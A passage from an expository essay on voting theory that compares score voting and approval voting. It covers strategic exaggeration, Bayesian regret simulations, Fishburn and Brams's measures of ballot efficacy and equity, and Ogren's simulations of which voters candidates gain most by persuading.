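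With only two candidates, those 98 ballots are not honest in the sense used here, because they don't use both ends of the scale. Stretching them would make A win by 98 votes to 1. But B can win again if there is a third candidate, C, even one with no chance of winning. If the 98 voters give A 100, B 99 and C 0, their ballots already use the whole scale, and B wins by 9,802 points to 9,800.

Arrow objected to adding up rescaled utilities because a loser's withdrawal can then change the winner, as it did in Menton's 15-voter example. Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, replies that voters should judge each candidate on a fixed scale, whoever else is running. A loser's withdrawal would then not change the winner, but voters who like or dislike all the candidates would leave much of the scale unused.

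Hillinger argues for counting intensity by noting that any decision that isn't unanimous has winners and losers, so choosing a rule for making such decisions implies a judgement about whose gains outweigh whose losses. A common voting scale makes that comparison explicit. Like Weber, he also imagines people who don't yet know which preferences they will hold. He argues that selfish delegates to a constitutional convention in that position would want the rule that elects the candidate with the highest average utility. If scores measure utilities, that rule is Score Voting.

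He concedes that voters in a two-way contest have a strong incentive to use the whole scale, and expects voters to be more sincere when several candidates are running. But a race with several candidates can still be a two-way contest. The 55 to 45 election has three candidates, and its voters have the same incentive to exaggerate their preference between A and B as they would if C were not running.

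### Scores that leave part of the scale unused

A voter who scores every candidate between 6 and 8 on a 0 to 10 scale has a weight of at most 2 between any two of them. If her scores are otherwise in proportion to her utilities, her ballot has a fifth of the force of an honest one. People sometimes want this, as when friends choosing a restaurant score the options close together so that anyone with a strong preference can decide. Others may just be grading the candidates, as many of the French voters seem to have been.

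Darlington measured how exposed such voters are by simulating a two-candidate race. He spread 999 voters along a line in a bell curve and put A at the centre and B a little to one side, so that 551 voters were closer to A and 448 to B. Each voter's rating of a candidate was 10 minus the distance between them. A won on these ratings. He then changed the ballots of B's supporters one at a time, starting with the most extreme, to give B the highest rating that anyone had given and A the lowest. B won after 9 ballots had changed.

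No voter's honest ratings of the two candidates differed by more than 0.257 points, because the candidates were only that far apart. Each exaggerator rated them more than 3.3 points apart, about thirteen times as much. If all the voters had stretched their ratings to the ends of the scale, every ballot would have had equal weight and A would have won by 551 to 448. Darlington's landslide was vulnerable because the voters didn't stretch their scores. Failing to stretch scores hurts a voter far more than refusing to distort them.

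If the voter with utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 0 thinks all six ties are equally likely, her honest ballot gains 219, in units of the common pivot probability. The six pairs of candidates contribute 9, 36, 100, 9, 49 and 16. Her best ballot, (10, 10, 0, 0), gains 260. If she squeezed her honest scores into the range from 6 to 8, she would gain only 43.8. Stretching those scores to the full range raises her gain from 17 percent of the best possible to 84 percent, and exaggerating adds the remaining 16 percentage points.

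### What an honest ballot costs its user

The 84 percent depends on how many candidates are running and how the voter's utilities are spaced. With three candidates and equally likely ties, the honest ballot is worth at least 93 percent of the best one. The loss is largest when the middle candidate's utility is about 7.3 or 2.7, and there is no loss when it is exactly 5. With more candidates, an honest voter gives more middle scores and loses more. If utilities are evenly spaced, her ballot is worth 83 percent of the best one with four or five candidates and 78 percent with six or seven. As the number of candidates grows, the figure approaches two thirds.

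Shentrup (2008), in *Range Voting "threshhold strategy" made easy*, cites similar figures from studies of three-candidate and five-candidate elections. An honest ballot was about 91 percent or more as effective as a perfectly strategic one with three candidates, and 80 percent or more with five. If the 91 percent is an average, those studies can't have assumed both fully stretched ballots and equally likely ties in a large electorate, because under those assumptions even the worst case is 93 percent. Both sets of figures still suggest that a voter who knows little about the race loses little by being honest.

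A voter who has seen the polls can lose much more by voting honestly. Under the earlier close-race probabilities, the voter with utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 0 got only 56 percent as much from her honest ballot as she could have from her best one. In the 55 to 45 election, where only A and B can win, every honest ballot is worth 30 percent of the best one. When only two candidates can win, this share is the difference between their honest scores divided by the length of the scale.

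Shentrup acknowledges this exception and suggests a ballot that is still mostly honest. The voter gives the top score to the frontrunner she prefers and anyone she likes more, gives the bottom score to the other frontrunner and anyone she likes less, and scores everyone in between honestly. In his example, from the 2008 Democratic presidential primary, Barack Obama has a utility of 8, John Edwards 1 and Hillary Clinton 0, and five other candidates fall between 3 and 10. He puts the chances of winning at 45 percent for Obama, 43 percent for Clinton, 12 percent for Edwards and effectively zero for the rest.

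If the chance that two candidates tie is proportional to the product of their chances of winning, Shentrup's honest ballot is 78 percent as effective as the best one. Giving 10s to Obama and the candidates Shentrup likes more than him raises that to 98 percent. The ballot loses the remaining 2 percent because it gives Edwards a 1 instead of a 0.

These percentages describe one voter's influence, but the loss across a whole camp can decide the election. A's 55 honest supporters together give A a lead of 165 points over B, out of a possible 550.

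### Bayesian regret

When five of B's supporters exaggerate and elect B, the total utility of the winner falls from 865 to 835. This difference of 30 is the election's regret, which is the total utility of the best candidate minus that of the winner. The *Bayesian regret* of a voting method is its average regret over many random elections.

Smith (2000), in *Range voting*, estimated it for 31 combinations of voting method and voter behaviour. In each simulated election, a computer assigned every voter a utility for every candidate, cast the ballots by a fixed rule and found the winner. He tried 144 settings, with 5 to 200 voters, 2 to 5 candidates and six ways of generating utilities, and ran at least 666,666 elections for each result. The table gives some results for 20 voters whose utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

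| Method and ballots | Regret, 3 candidates | Regret, 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Score Voting, honest | 0.093 | 0.049 |
| Approval Voting, mean-utility rule | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Score or Approval Voting, threshold midway between two frontrunners | 0.226 | 0.318 |
| A Condorcet method, honest rankings | 0.190 | 0.222 |
| Plurality, honest | 0.261 | 0.486 |
| Plurality, best of two frontrunners | 0.507 | 0.915 |
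| Winner picked at random | 1.094 | 1.502 |

Even honest score ballots produce some regret, because stretching each ballot to the full scale discards how much each voter cares compared with the others. With three candidates, honest ballots lose about 9 percent of what the best choice would gain over a random one. When everyone exaggerates by giving only top and bottom scores, the loss is 13 percent with the mean-utility rule and 21 percent when voters follow the polls. Even the 21 percent loss, more than double the honest one, is smaller than the loss under honest plurality. Score Voting had the lowest regret in all 144 settings, both when voters were honest and when they were strategic.

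The comparison for strategic voters is less reliable than the one for honest voters. Smith's simulated polls always list the first two candidates as the frontrunners, and the utilities are random, so the frontrunners are unrelated to actual support. Under plurality, strategic voters therefore hold a majority vote between two arbitrary candidates. Smith also simulated a majority vote between a random pair, and its regret was the same 0.507. Frontrunners in real polls tend to have substantial support, so strategic voters should do better than these figures suggest, especially under plurality.

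The ranking of voting methods also depends on voters being equally strategic under each one. Honest rankings counted by a Condorcet method beat poll-driven score ballots by 0.190 to 0.226, and the advantage reaches 30 percent with five candidates. Smith concedes that the Condorcet method would perform better if many voters wrongly believed that honesty was their best strategy under it but understood strategy under Score Voting. He thinks this is conceivable because he once held that belief himself.

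Some evidence suggests that voting methods differ in how much they tempt voters to vote dishonestly. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) tested eight methods on elections generated in three ways. It checked whether honest voting is a "core equilibrium", meaning that no group of voters could all gain by changing their ballots together. Honest voting fails this test in the 55 to 45 election because five of B's supporters can gain. Approval Voting and Score Voting were among the four methods most vulnerable to strategic voting. The least vulnerable was the Hare method, or instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices.

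The way a simulation generates utilities also matters. Darlington cites a study of hundreds of real elections by Tideman and Plassmann, which found that "spatial" models, where voters prefer the candidates closest to them on the issues, fit the data far better than models in which candidates differ only in overall quality. Smith included issues in most of his settings, and the order was the same with 50 voters, two issues and three candidates. Regret was 0.074 for honest score ballots, 0.104 for the mean-utility rule and 0.157 for poll-driven ballots. But he calculated utilities by multiplying voters' positions by candidates' positions, not from the distance between them as a spatial model does.

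A later page on his website, *Range Voting and Best Voting Systems*, reports a stronger result. In a model with three candidates and random bell-curve utilities, Score Voting has less regret than any method based on rankings, for any mixture of honest and strategic voters. But the page also describes a model where utilities depend on distance, in which a Condorcet method is optimal and Score Voting isn't.

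All these differences shrink when voters misjudge the candidates. When Smith added large random errors to 200 simulated voters' knowledge of their own utilities, Score Voting still came first, but the choice of method mattered much less. With three candidates, regret was 2.60 for honest score ballots, 2.70 for poll-driven ones and 2.93 for strategic plurality, compared with 3.45 for picking a winner at random.

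None of the figures in the table mixes honest voters with exaggerators. *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters (Executive Summary)*, also on Smith's website, examines elections where one side is more strategic than the other. In simulations designed to make the effect severe, this imbalance raised Score Voting's regret, but not enough to make it perform worse than instant-runoff voting or Condorcet methods.

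Even when regret is low, people can still object that exaggerators gain at honest voters' expense. Regret depends on everyone's total utility, so it doesn't change if honest voters lose 100 units and exaggerators gain 100.

### Would Approval Voting be fairer to honest voters?

Critics of Score Voting argue that it rewards voters who exaggerate and penalizes those who take the scale at face value. Since the best ballots use only the top and bottom scores, these critics prefer approval ballots, which have no weaker middle scores for an unwary voter to choose. Middle scores add useful detail on a grant panel whose members all want the group's best judgement. But in a contested election, some voters will use them and lose influence to those who exaggerate.

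Strategic voters have an undisputed advantage under Score Voting, but moving to Approval Voting may not remove it. The Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for other methods, lists both in *gaming the vote* among the methods where strategic voting is likely to give a voter an edge over others. It considers the problem far worse under plurality.

Shentrup (2013), in *Score Voting vs. Approval Voting*, defends middle scores partly because some voters use them knowingly to express an opinion, just as about 10 percent of those who preferred the Green Party in 2000 voted for Ralph Nader although he had almost no chance. Shentrup also argues that honest voters tend to give others more utility than they give up. This holds in the election that B won by 890 to 730, where A's honest supporters gave up 110 units and B's supporters gained 270. It doesn't hold in the election that five exaggerators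 swung to B, where A's supporters lost 165 units and B's gained only 135. Shentrup's claim is about averages, and the regret figures support it when all voters are honest or all are strategic.

If voters score honestly only because they don't know that exaggerating would give them more influence, it is harder to argue that they give up that influence willingly. Shentrup presumes that such voters are few. Many French voters left part of the scale unused, which gives some reason to doubt this, although their ballots did not affect any election result.

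His other answer is that naive voters might do even worse with an approval ballot. Whether they do depends on which ties are likely. When all ties are equally likely, the voter with utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 0 gains 219 from honest scores, 190 from approving only her favourite, A, and 210 from approving everyone but her last choice. Only approving both A and B, which gains 260, beats honest scores. With the earlier close-race probabilities, though, approving only A gains her 18, compared with 15.1 from honest scores.

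Smith, who guessed that about 10 percent of voters would be honest, gives an example from the mathematician Donald Saari in which a few honest voters are enough to elect the candidate nearly everyone likes best. Of 1,000 voters, 999 like A best, B almost as much and C far less, and one prefers C to B and B to A. If everyone approves their top two candidates, B beats A by 1,000 to 999. Under Score Voting, A wins if eleven or more of the 999 honestly score A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0. A would also win if two of them approved only A.

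Approval ballots protect honest voters from exaggerators in some elections but make them more vulnerable in others. Suppose honest voters approve every candidate with a utility above 5. In the 55 to 45 election, where everyone's second choice has a utility of 7, they would all approve both A and B, who would tie at 100. One B supporter could then elect B by approving only B, whereas under Score Voting it took five exaggerators. If the second choice's utility were 4 instead, everyone would approve only their favourite, and A would win by 55 to 45. No B supporter could gain by exaggerating, because every ballot would already have full weight between A and B. Under Score Voting, honest ballots would give A a lead of 730 to 670, which 16 exaggerators could overturn.

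## How equal influence is when everyone exaggerates

When every voter exaggerates, no one has less influence than anyone else because they scored honestly. In the 55 to 45 election, A beats B by 550 points to 450. Every ballot puts 10 points between the two, so A's ten extra supporters give it a lead of 100 points. A voter who likes B nearly as much as A has the same influence as one who can't stand B.

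The same thing happens in any contest between two candidates when all the ballots use only the top and bottom scores. Divide every score by the top one, so that each ballot consists of 1s and 0s and a 1 is an approval. A ballot with a 1 for A and a 0 for B adds one to A's lead over B, and the reverse ballot subtracts one. A ballot that approves both adds one to each total, which leaves the lead unchanged, and a ballot that approves neither adds nothing. Therefore

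A's total − B's total = (voters who approve A but not B) − (voters who approve B but not A).

The margin between two candidates is a count of the voters who score them differently. Each of these voters has a weight of one in that contest, however mild her preference, and everyone else has a weight of zero.

In *Approval voting is the Only Internally Consistent Cardinal Method*, the blogger eigentaylor proves that a single middle score is enough to let a candidate win on total score when more voters prefer the opponent. Suppose A's supporters all give B a fraction *s* of the top score, while B's supporters give A nothing. B can then win as long as A's supporters make up less than 1/(2 − *s*) of voters. If A's supporters give B an honest 7 out of 10, that limit is about 77 percent.

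### Who drops out of the count

Voters who approve both of two candidates have zero weight in the contest between them, but they can still decide who wins, because one candidate may lose more supporters from the count this way than the other. In 1985 the Institute of Management Sciences, a professional society, sent its members an experimental approval ballot along with the official one. Fishburn and Little (1986), in *An Experiment in Approval Voting*, report that in a three-candidate race C beat B by 835 votes to 827 on the official ballot, where members could mark only one name. On the approval ballots B beat C by 1,038 to 908, so 130 more members approved B but not C than approved C but not B.

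Members also ranked the candidates, and from these rankings Fishburn and Little estimated that a two-way race would have ended 914.2 to 913.8. B did better on the approval ballots mainly because 43 percent of C's voters also approved B, while only 27 percent of B's voters also approved C. A voter who approved both had no effect on the contest between B and C, even if she ranked one above the other.

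In the electorate without a Condorcet winner, 40 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, A, B. If all voters approve their top two, B wins with 75 approvals to A's 65 and C's 60. B beats A by 35 to 25 among the voters who approved only one of them, although 65 of the 100 prefer A, because the other 40 who prefer A approved both. Voters' preferences can form a cycle, but head counts taken from approval ballots can't, as eigentaylor notes, because they always agree with the order of the totals.

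### Three meanings of equal influence

Under the first and weakest meaning, influence is equal if everyone may cast the same ballots and the count ignores who cast which. Brams and Fishburn (2002), in *Voting Procedures*, call this condition anonymity. It fails, for example, when a committee's chair breaks ties or when some members' ballots count more than others'. Score Voting, Approval Voting and plurality all satisfy it. Score Voting does so even when an honest voter has a weight of 3 between the contenders and an exaggerator has 10, since either could have cast the other's ballot.

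The second meaning requires that every ballot have an opposite that cancels it. The Equal Vote Coalition calls this the Test of Balance, and its founder, Mark Frohnmayer, proposed it to check whether votes have equal weight. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) give a formal version in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*. For any ballot, there must be another that reverses all its preferences, such that adding both never changes the result. Wolk is the coalition's executive director. The paper connects the test to *Wesberry v. Sanders*, a 1964 case in which the US Supreme Court required votes to have equal weight "as nearly as is practicable".

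Under Score Voting, every ballot has an opposite that cancels it. The opposite of (10, 7, 4, 0) is (0, 3, 6, 10), and together they give every candidate 10 points. Approval Voting also has this property. With four candidates, a ballot for A and B cancels one for C and D. Plurality lacks it when there are three or more candidates, because cancelling a vote for A would take a ballot for everyone else, and Plurality lets each voter choose only one candidate.

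Wolk and colleagues argue that this matters when one side runs more candidates than the other. Suppose 51 percent of voters favour a party with three candidates and 49 percent favour a party with one. Under plurality, the larger group may split 17, 17 and 17 and lose. Under Approval Voting, its members can guarantee a win by approving all three, even if they don't know which is strongest.

The test depends only on which ballots voters could cast. A voter who scores two candidates 8 and 6 has a fifth of the possible weight between them, but the test is satisfied because someone else could score them 6 and 8. The Equal Vote Coalition acknowledges part of this problem by counting Score Voting as guaranteeing an equal vote only if every ballot uses both ends of the scale. Even then, ballots can have unequal weight between two given candidates. The honest ballot (10, 7, 0) uses both ends but has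 a weight of only 3 between the first two.

The strictness of the test also depends on its wording. The *Cancellation criterion* from Technically Exists, a website about voting theory, requires only that each ballot have some other ballot that cancels it, while the site's *Equality criterion* requires every ballot with the opposite preferences to cancel it. Score Voting fails the stricter version if "opposite" simply means a reversed order. For example, the ballots (10, 7, 0) and (0, 9, 10) have opposite orders but add up to (10, 16, 10), which helps the middle candidate. If everyone exaggerates by using only the top and bottom scores, the two versions no longer differ, because each ballot that separates any candidates has exactly one reversal, which always cancels it.

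The third and most demanding meaning is that everyone should gain equally from voting as well as she can. Fishburn and Brams examined Approval Voting by this standard in 1981. Their analysis also bears on the common complaint that Approval Voting violates "one person, one vote" because some people mark more names than others. *COWPEA (Candidates Optimally Weighted in Proportional Election using Approval voting)* (2023) reports a common reply, that extra approvals don't bring extra power because approving everyone has the same effect as approving no one. Those two ballots do have the same effect, but between these extremes the number of approvals makes a difference.

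### How much a ballot can change

Fishburn and Brams measure how much a ballot changes the set of candidates who finish first, which has more than one member if there is a tie. They compare the sets with and without the ballot, divide the number of candidates in both by the number in either, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose A and B would tie for first without one voter's ballot, and she approves A but not B. The set shrinks from A and B to A alone, so the change is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If a random draw breaks ties, she has also raised A's chance of winning by 1/2, from 1/2 to 1.

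A ballot's efficacy is the average of this change over every way the other voters could vote, with each combination counted equally. The mean-utility rule follows from the same assumption of random voting. With three candidates, six ballots separate at least one candidate from the others, so three other voters can vote in 216 ways. Approving one candidate has an efficacy of 177/648, or about 27 percent, and approving two has 135/648, or about 21 percent.

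With three candidates, approving one is slightly more effective than approving two in an electorate of any size. The advantage comes entirely from near-ties among all three. In an exact three-way tie, for example, approving one candidate raises that candidate's chance of winning from one third to certainty, while approving two raises their combined chance only from two thirds to certainty. In near-ties between two candidates, the two kinds of ballot do equally well on average. The difference becomes negligible in a large electorate because three-way near-ties do.

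For large electorates, Fishburn and Brams prove that approving *k* of *m* candidates has an efficacy proportional to *k*(*m* − *k*). The proof counts the pairs of candidates that a ballot separates:

1. Nearly all the near-ties that one ballot could affect involve just two candidates, because larger ones are so much rarer.
2. The ballot matters only if the voter approves one of the two, *x*, and not the other, *y*. If they are level, her vote makes *x* win outright. If *y* is one vote ahead, her vote creates a tie. Either way, *x*'s chance rises by one half.
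3. There are *k* choices for *x* and *m* − *k* choices for *y*, which makes *k*(*m* − *k*) pairs.
4. Since the others vote at random, every pair is equally likely to be in a near-tie, so efficacy is proportional to the number of pairs.

This is the table of pairs separated:

| Candidates | Approve 1 | Approve 2 | Approve 3 | Approve 4 | Approve 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | | | |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | | |
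| 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | |
| 10 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 |

With four candidates, approving two is a third more effective than approving one or three. With five, approving two or three is 50% more effective than approving one or four. Approving one of five is as effective as approving four because a ballot and its opposite separate the same pairs of candidates. Approval Voting can therefore pass the Test of Balance and still give some ballots much more effect than others.

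The count extends to score ballots if we add up the weights for all pairs of candidates. With four candidates, (10, 10, 0, 0) has a total weight of 40 and (10, 0, 0, 0) has 30. The honest ballot (10, 7, 4, 0) has 33, so averaged over all possible ties, it has more effect than giving a 10 to the favourite and nothing to anyone else.

### Power and equity

Fishburn and Brams define a voter's power as the efficacy of her best ballot. When the others vote at random, that ballot follows the mean-utility rule, so her power depends on how many candidates she rates above her average. The voter with utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 0 approves two candidates and separates four pairs. If her utilities were 10, 3, 2 and 0, she would approve only her favourite and separate three pairs. She has less power in the second case only because her utilities are spaced differently. In a three-candidate race, everyone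 approves one or two candidates, and either ballot separates two pairs, so all voters are equally powerful.

Plurality voting gives every voter the same power because everyone marks one name, but voters with equal power can benefit very unequally. Fishburn and Brams therefore define equity separately from power. Under their definition, a voting system treats two voters equally if their best ballots bring them the same expected gain in utility.

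They work this out for dichotomous voters, who see candidates only as acceptable or unacceptable. Such a voter has a utility of 1 if an acceptable candidate wins and 0 otherwise, so her best approval ballot marks exactly the acceptable candidates. Brams and Fishburn's 2002 chapter proves that only dichotomous voters have a single approval ballot that is at least as good as every other in all circumstances. A dichotomous voter's gain is the efficacy of that ballot, so she gains most if she accepts about half the field and least if she accepts only one candidate or all but one.

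Under plurality, a voter who accepts four of five candidates can vote for only one of them. Her vote raises that candidate's chance of winning by some small amount *E* and, because the other voters vote at random, lowers each of the other four candidates' chances by *E*/4. She likes three of those four just as much as the one she chose, so the chance that a candidate she accepts wins rises by only *E*/4. For a voter who accepts only one candidate, it rises by the full *E*.

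| Candidates | Best-placed voter's gain ÷ worst-placed voter's, approval | Same ratio, plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 9 |

In a later chapter, Brams and Fishburn compare a voter who likes four of five candidates and despises the fifth with one who greatly prefers a single candidate, and find Approval Voting equitable to both. In the large-electorate model, the two voters gain the same amount because each separates four pairs of candidates. However, a voter who approved two of the five would gain 50% more than either.

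Influence is less equal when some voters have more finely graded opinions. A voter's gain is the sum of the utility differences across the pairs she separates, with her favourite at 1 and her least liked candidate at 0. In a three-candidate race, a dichotomous voter gains 2, but one who rates the middle candidate at 0.5 gains only 1.5. This raises approval voting's ratio of largest to smallest gain from 1 to 1.33. With ten candidates, the ratio rises from 2.78 to 5, while plurality's stays at 9. Fishburn and Brams likewise report that plurality's disadvantage shrinks but remains when they allow general preferences.

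All these comparisons put every voter's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1, so they measure how well a voting method serves a voter's relative preferences among the candidates, without accounting for how much she has at stake.

### When the polls show who can win

The assumption that others vote at random implies that, in a five-candidate race, 17 percent of ballots approve one candidate, 33 percent two, 33 percent three and 17 percent four. In the five-candidate race in the 1985 experiment, Fishburn and Little found that 8 percent of members approved one candidate, 46 percent two, 36 percent three, 5 percent four and 4 percent all five. The race was for two seats, and the official ballot allowed two votes, which probably drew people towards approving two.

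Random ballots in a three-candidate race would approve one candidate as often as two. In one of the experiment's two such races, 46 percent of ballots approved one candidate and 49 percent approved two. In the other, 54 percent approved one and 33 percent approved two. The remaining 13 percent approved all three, so those ballots had no influence. The abstract of the published version of *An Experiment in Approval Voting* describes the members' behaviour as "roughly, but not exactly, consistent" with the theory of efficacy.

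The other implication, that all ties are equally likely, is much harder to defend in a public election, because voters have polls. Weber's *Approval Voting* gives a professional society's choice of officers as a typical case of voters who know little about each other's intentions, so the assumption fits the 1985 experiment unusually well.

Fishburn and Brams partly allow for this by leaving out fringe candidates. *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers* (2024) describes a similar case, in which only some candidates have a reasonable chance of winning and nearly all voters prefer them to the rest. The formula then applies only to these contenders. If there are *c* contenders and a voter approves *j* of them, she separates *j*(*c* − *j*) pairs that matter, regardless of how many hopeless candidates she also approves.

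Even among contenders, some ties are usually more likely than others. Suppose there are three contenders, and the close-race probabilities are 0.6 for A and B, 0.3 for A and C, and 0.1 for B and C. A ballot that sets A apart from the other two, by approving either A alone or both B and C, can affect 90 percent of near-ties. A ballot that sets B apart can affect 70 percent, and one that sets C apart can affect 40 percent. The equality that Fishburn and Brams found for three candidates disappears because a ballot's influence now depends on which candidate it sets apart, regardless of how many names the voter marks.

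When there are two clear contenders, the number of candidates a voter approves has almost no effect on that voter's influence. Suppose five candidates are running, and a near-tie has a 91 percent chance of being between A and B and a 1 percent chance of being between each of the other nine pairs.

| Candidates approved | Share of near-ties where the ballot has weight, all ties equally likely | Same share, A and B far ahead |
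|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 94% |
| A, C | 60% | 96% |
| A, C, D | 60% | 96% |
| A, C, D, E | 40% | 94% |
| A, B | 60% | 6% |
| C | 40% | 4% |

Among voters who approve only one of the two contenders, A and B, the difference between the strongest and weakest ballots falls from 50 percent to about 2 percent. If A and B were the only candidates who could tie, the difference would be zero, whether a voter approved one candidate or four. A gap remains between these voters and those who approve both contenders or neither.

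In a two-way race between A and B, a strategic voter with even a slight preference approves only the one she prefers, because approving both or neither would give her no influence over which of them wins. A voter who likes them equally loses nothing by approving both. So everyone who cares which contender wins has a weight of one.

When everyone exaggerates, voters have equal weight but still don't gain equally. Suppose one voter has utilities of 10 and 7 for the two contenders, and another has utilities of 10 and 0. If both vote honestly, their ballots have weights of 3 and 10. Expected gain is proportional to weight times utility difference, so their gains are in the ratio 9 to 100. If both exaggerate, each ballot has a weight of 10 and the ratio is 30 to 100. The gap is narrower, but the second voter still gains more because she has more to lose if the contender she likes less wins.

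## Which voters a candidate gains most by persuading

Candidates have limited time and must choose which voters to try to persuade. To a candidate, a voter's influence is the gain from slightly improving that voter's opinion of the candidate. Exaggeration concentrates this kind of influence in a few voters, even when every ballot has full weight.

Suppose 100 voters rate candidate X, with ratings spread evenly from 0 to 10, one voter per tenth of a point. A good speech raises every rating by half a point, up to the maximum of 10. If the voters copy their ratings onto their ballots, X gains half a point from each of 95 voters and slightly less from the five who rated X highest, for a total of 48.75 points. If instead each voter gives X a 10 when her rating is above 5 and a 0 otherwise, the speech changes only five ballots, and X gains 10 points from each.

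| Rating before the speech | Voters | Gain from honest scores | Gain from top-and-bottom scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4.5 | 45 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 4.5 to 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 5 to 10 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **50** | **50** |

If X's campaign can reach only five people, it gains 2.5 points from almost any five honest voters. Among exaggerators, it gains 50 points from five who are just below the threshold and nothing from anyone else. In a mixed electorate, persuading one exaggerator just below the threshold therefore adds as many points as persuading twenty honest voters.

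The two totals match only because the ratings are evenly spread. Suppose 46 voters rate X below 3, another 46 rate X above 7, and the other eight are evenly spaced in between. The speech then moves one exaggerating voter across the threshold, for a gain of 10 points. If all 100 ratings are instead evenly spread between 4 and 6, it moves 25 voters and gains 250 points. Honest scores would add about 50 points in both cases. When voters exaggerate and opinion of a candidate is sharply divided, mild persuasion therefore adds very little to the candidate's total.

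### What stretching does to honest ballots

Those honest voters copied their ratings directly, but an honest ballot here also stretches the ratings to span the full scale. Suppose one utility at a time rises by half a point for the voter with utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 0 for A, B, C and D.

| Utility raised | New honest ballot | Gain on A | Gain on B | Gain on C | Gain on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
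| A, to 10.5 | (10, 6.67, 3.81, 0) | | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B, to 7.5 | (10, 7.5, 4, 0) | 0.5 | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C, to 4.5 | (10, 7, 4.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 0.5 |
| D, to 0.5 | (10, 6.84, 3.68, 0) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 | |

B and C gain the full half point on every rival. A already has a 10, so it gains only on B and C, whose scores fall. D stays at 0, so it also gains only on B and C. Averaged over the rivals, A and D gain about a third as much as B and C from the same change in the voter's opinion. With honest score ballots, a candidate therefore gains about equally by persuading voters anywhere in the middle of its range of support, and less by persuading those who like it best or least of all.

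Stretching also makes nearly indifferent voters' scores easier to change. A voter with utilities of 50, 41, 32 and 20 and a voter with utilities of 5, 4.1, 3.2 and 2 both cast the ballot (10, 7, 4, 0). If B's utility rises by half a unit for each of them, the first voter's score for B rises from 7 to 7.17 and the second's from 7 to 8.67. The second voter has a tenth as much at stake, so the same improvement changes her score ten times as much.

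### Thresholds that move

A strategic voter's threshold depends on her view of all the candidates, so persuading her about one can change her scores for the others. Suppose a voter has utilities of 10, 4.7, 4 and 0 for candidates A, B, C and D and follows the mean-utility rule. Her average is 4.675, so she gives top scores to A and B. If her utility for D rises by 0.5, her average rises to 4.8 and she drops B. D gains 10 points relative to B, although her score for D stays at 0. She would also drop B if her utility for A rose by 0.5.

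When the polls show A first and B second, the voters most worth persuading are those nearly indifferent between the two. An A supporter who comes to prefer B switches from giving A a 10 and B a 0 to giving A a 0 and B a 10, which moves the margin by 20 points. It doesn't matter whether her honest ratings of both candidates are near 10 or near 1. B's campaign has a better chance with a voter who honestly rates A at 2 and B at 1 than with one who rates A at 10 and B at 7, although the second likes B far more.

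Campaigns can also target a voter's threshold directly. *Campaign Management under Approval-Driven Voting Rules* (2015) points out that a candidate can gain approvals without changing any voter's ranking, and that voters may resist this less than an attempt to change their rankings. If C's campaign convinces the voter with utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 0 that D is leading instead of A, she will support C as well under the Leader Rule, although her opinion of C hasn't changed.

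### Ogren's simulations

Ogren (2023), in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, measured how much candidates gain from different voters under several voting methods. His simulated electorates have 72 voters and, in the main case, five candidates. Voters and candidates have positions on one or more issues, and the voters form clusters. For each electorate, the program does the following:

1. It fills in all the ballots by a fixed rule and finds the winner.
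2. It takes one candidate and sorts the voters from most opposed to most favourable. To make voters comparable, it first rescales each voter's utilities to have the same average and the same spread.
3. It divides the sorted voters into 24 groups of three.
4. It raises one group's utility for the candidate slightly, fills in the ballots again and recounts. It then does the same with a small reduction.
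5. It records whether the increase turned the candidate from a loser into a winner, or the reduction did the opposite. It subtracts the rare cases where being liked more made the candidate lose.

The nudge is about 11 percent of the standard deviation of a voter's utilities. In a five-candidate approval election, it gains the candidate an extra approval about 5 percent of the time. After many simulated elections (250,000 for the main result), Ogren divides each group's count by the average for all groups. Voters in a group with a value of 2 are, on average, twice as valuable to persuade as the typical voter. The Candidate Incentive Distribution graphs these values from the most opposed group to the most favourable. It shows how a method divides its incentives among voters, but not how often elections are close enough for persuasion to matter.

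Ogren uses two rules for approval ballots, one of them for voters who ignore polls. These voters rescale their utilities so that their favourite is at 1 and the average candidate is at 0, then approve everyone at 0.4 or above. This is stricter than the mean-utility rule, which sets the threshold at 0. The voter with utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 0 has an average of 5.25, so her threshold is 5.25 + 0.4 × 4.75 = 7.15 and she approves only A.

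He chose 0.4 by looking for a line that a voter would have no reason to abandon if everyone else used it. A line above the average makes sense in his electorates because opinions are correlated. If you like a candidate, others probably do too, so you can expect a winner somewhat better than the average candidate. When he made all utilities independent, the mean-utility rule was best again.

Voters who do use polls approve every candidate they consider at least as good as the one they expect to win, which is the threshold Smith derived in 2009. Each candidate's approval in the simulated polls has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

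### Where the peak lies

Among voters who ignore polls, plurality has by far the highest peak, and it lies well towards the favourable end. A plurality voter helps a candidate only by making that candidate her first choice, so a candidate gains almost nothing by courting voters who will never do that. Approval's peak is at the centre, because voters with a middling view of the candidate are close to the line between approving and not approving, like the five voters just below 5 in the first example.

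The curve is smoother than that example suggests, because each voter draws her line in a different place. It also stays well above zero at both ends. Ogren explains that a voter with an extreme opinion of a candidate is unlikely to change her mark for that candidate, but she becomes less inclined to approve the others if she comes to like the candidate more. This happened to B when the voter above warmed to D.

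The position of the peak depends on how freely people approve. If everyone approves only a favourite, the ballots are plurality ballots and the curve is plurality's. If everyone approves all but their least liked candidate, the peak moves far towards the opposed end. Ogren argues that voters who want influence will pull it back to the centre:

1. Suppose most voters approve very few candidates. The voters on the verge of approving a given candidate then like that candidate more than most people do, so the peak lies on the favourable side.
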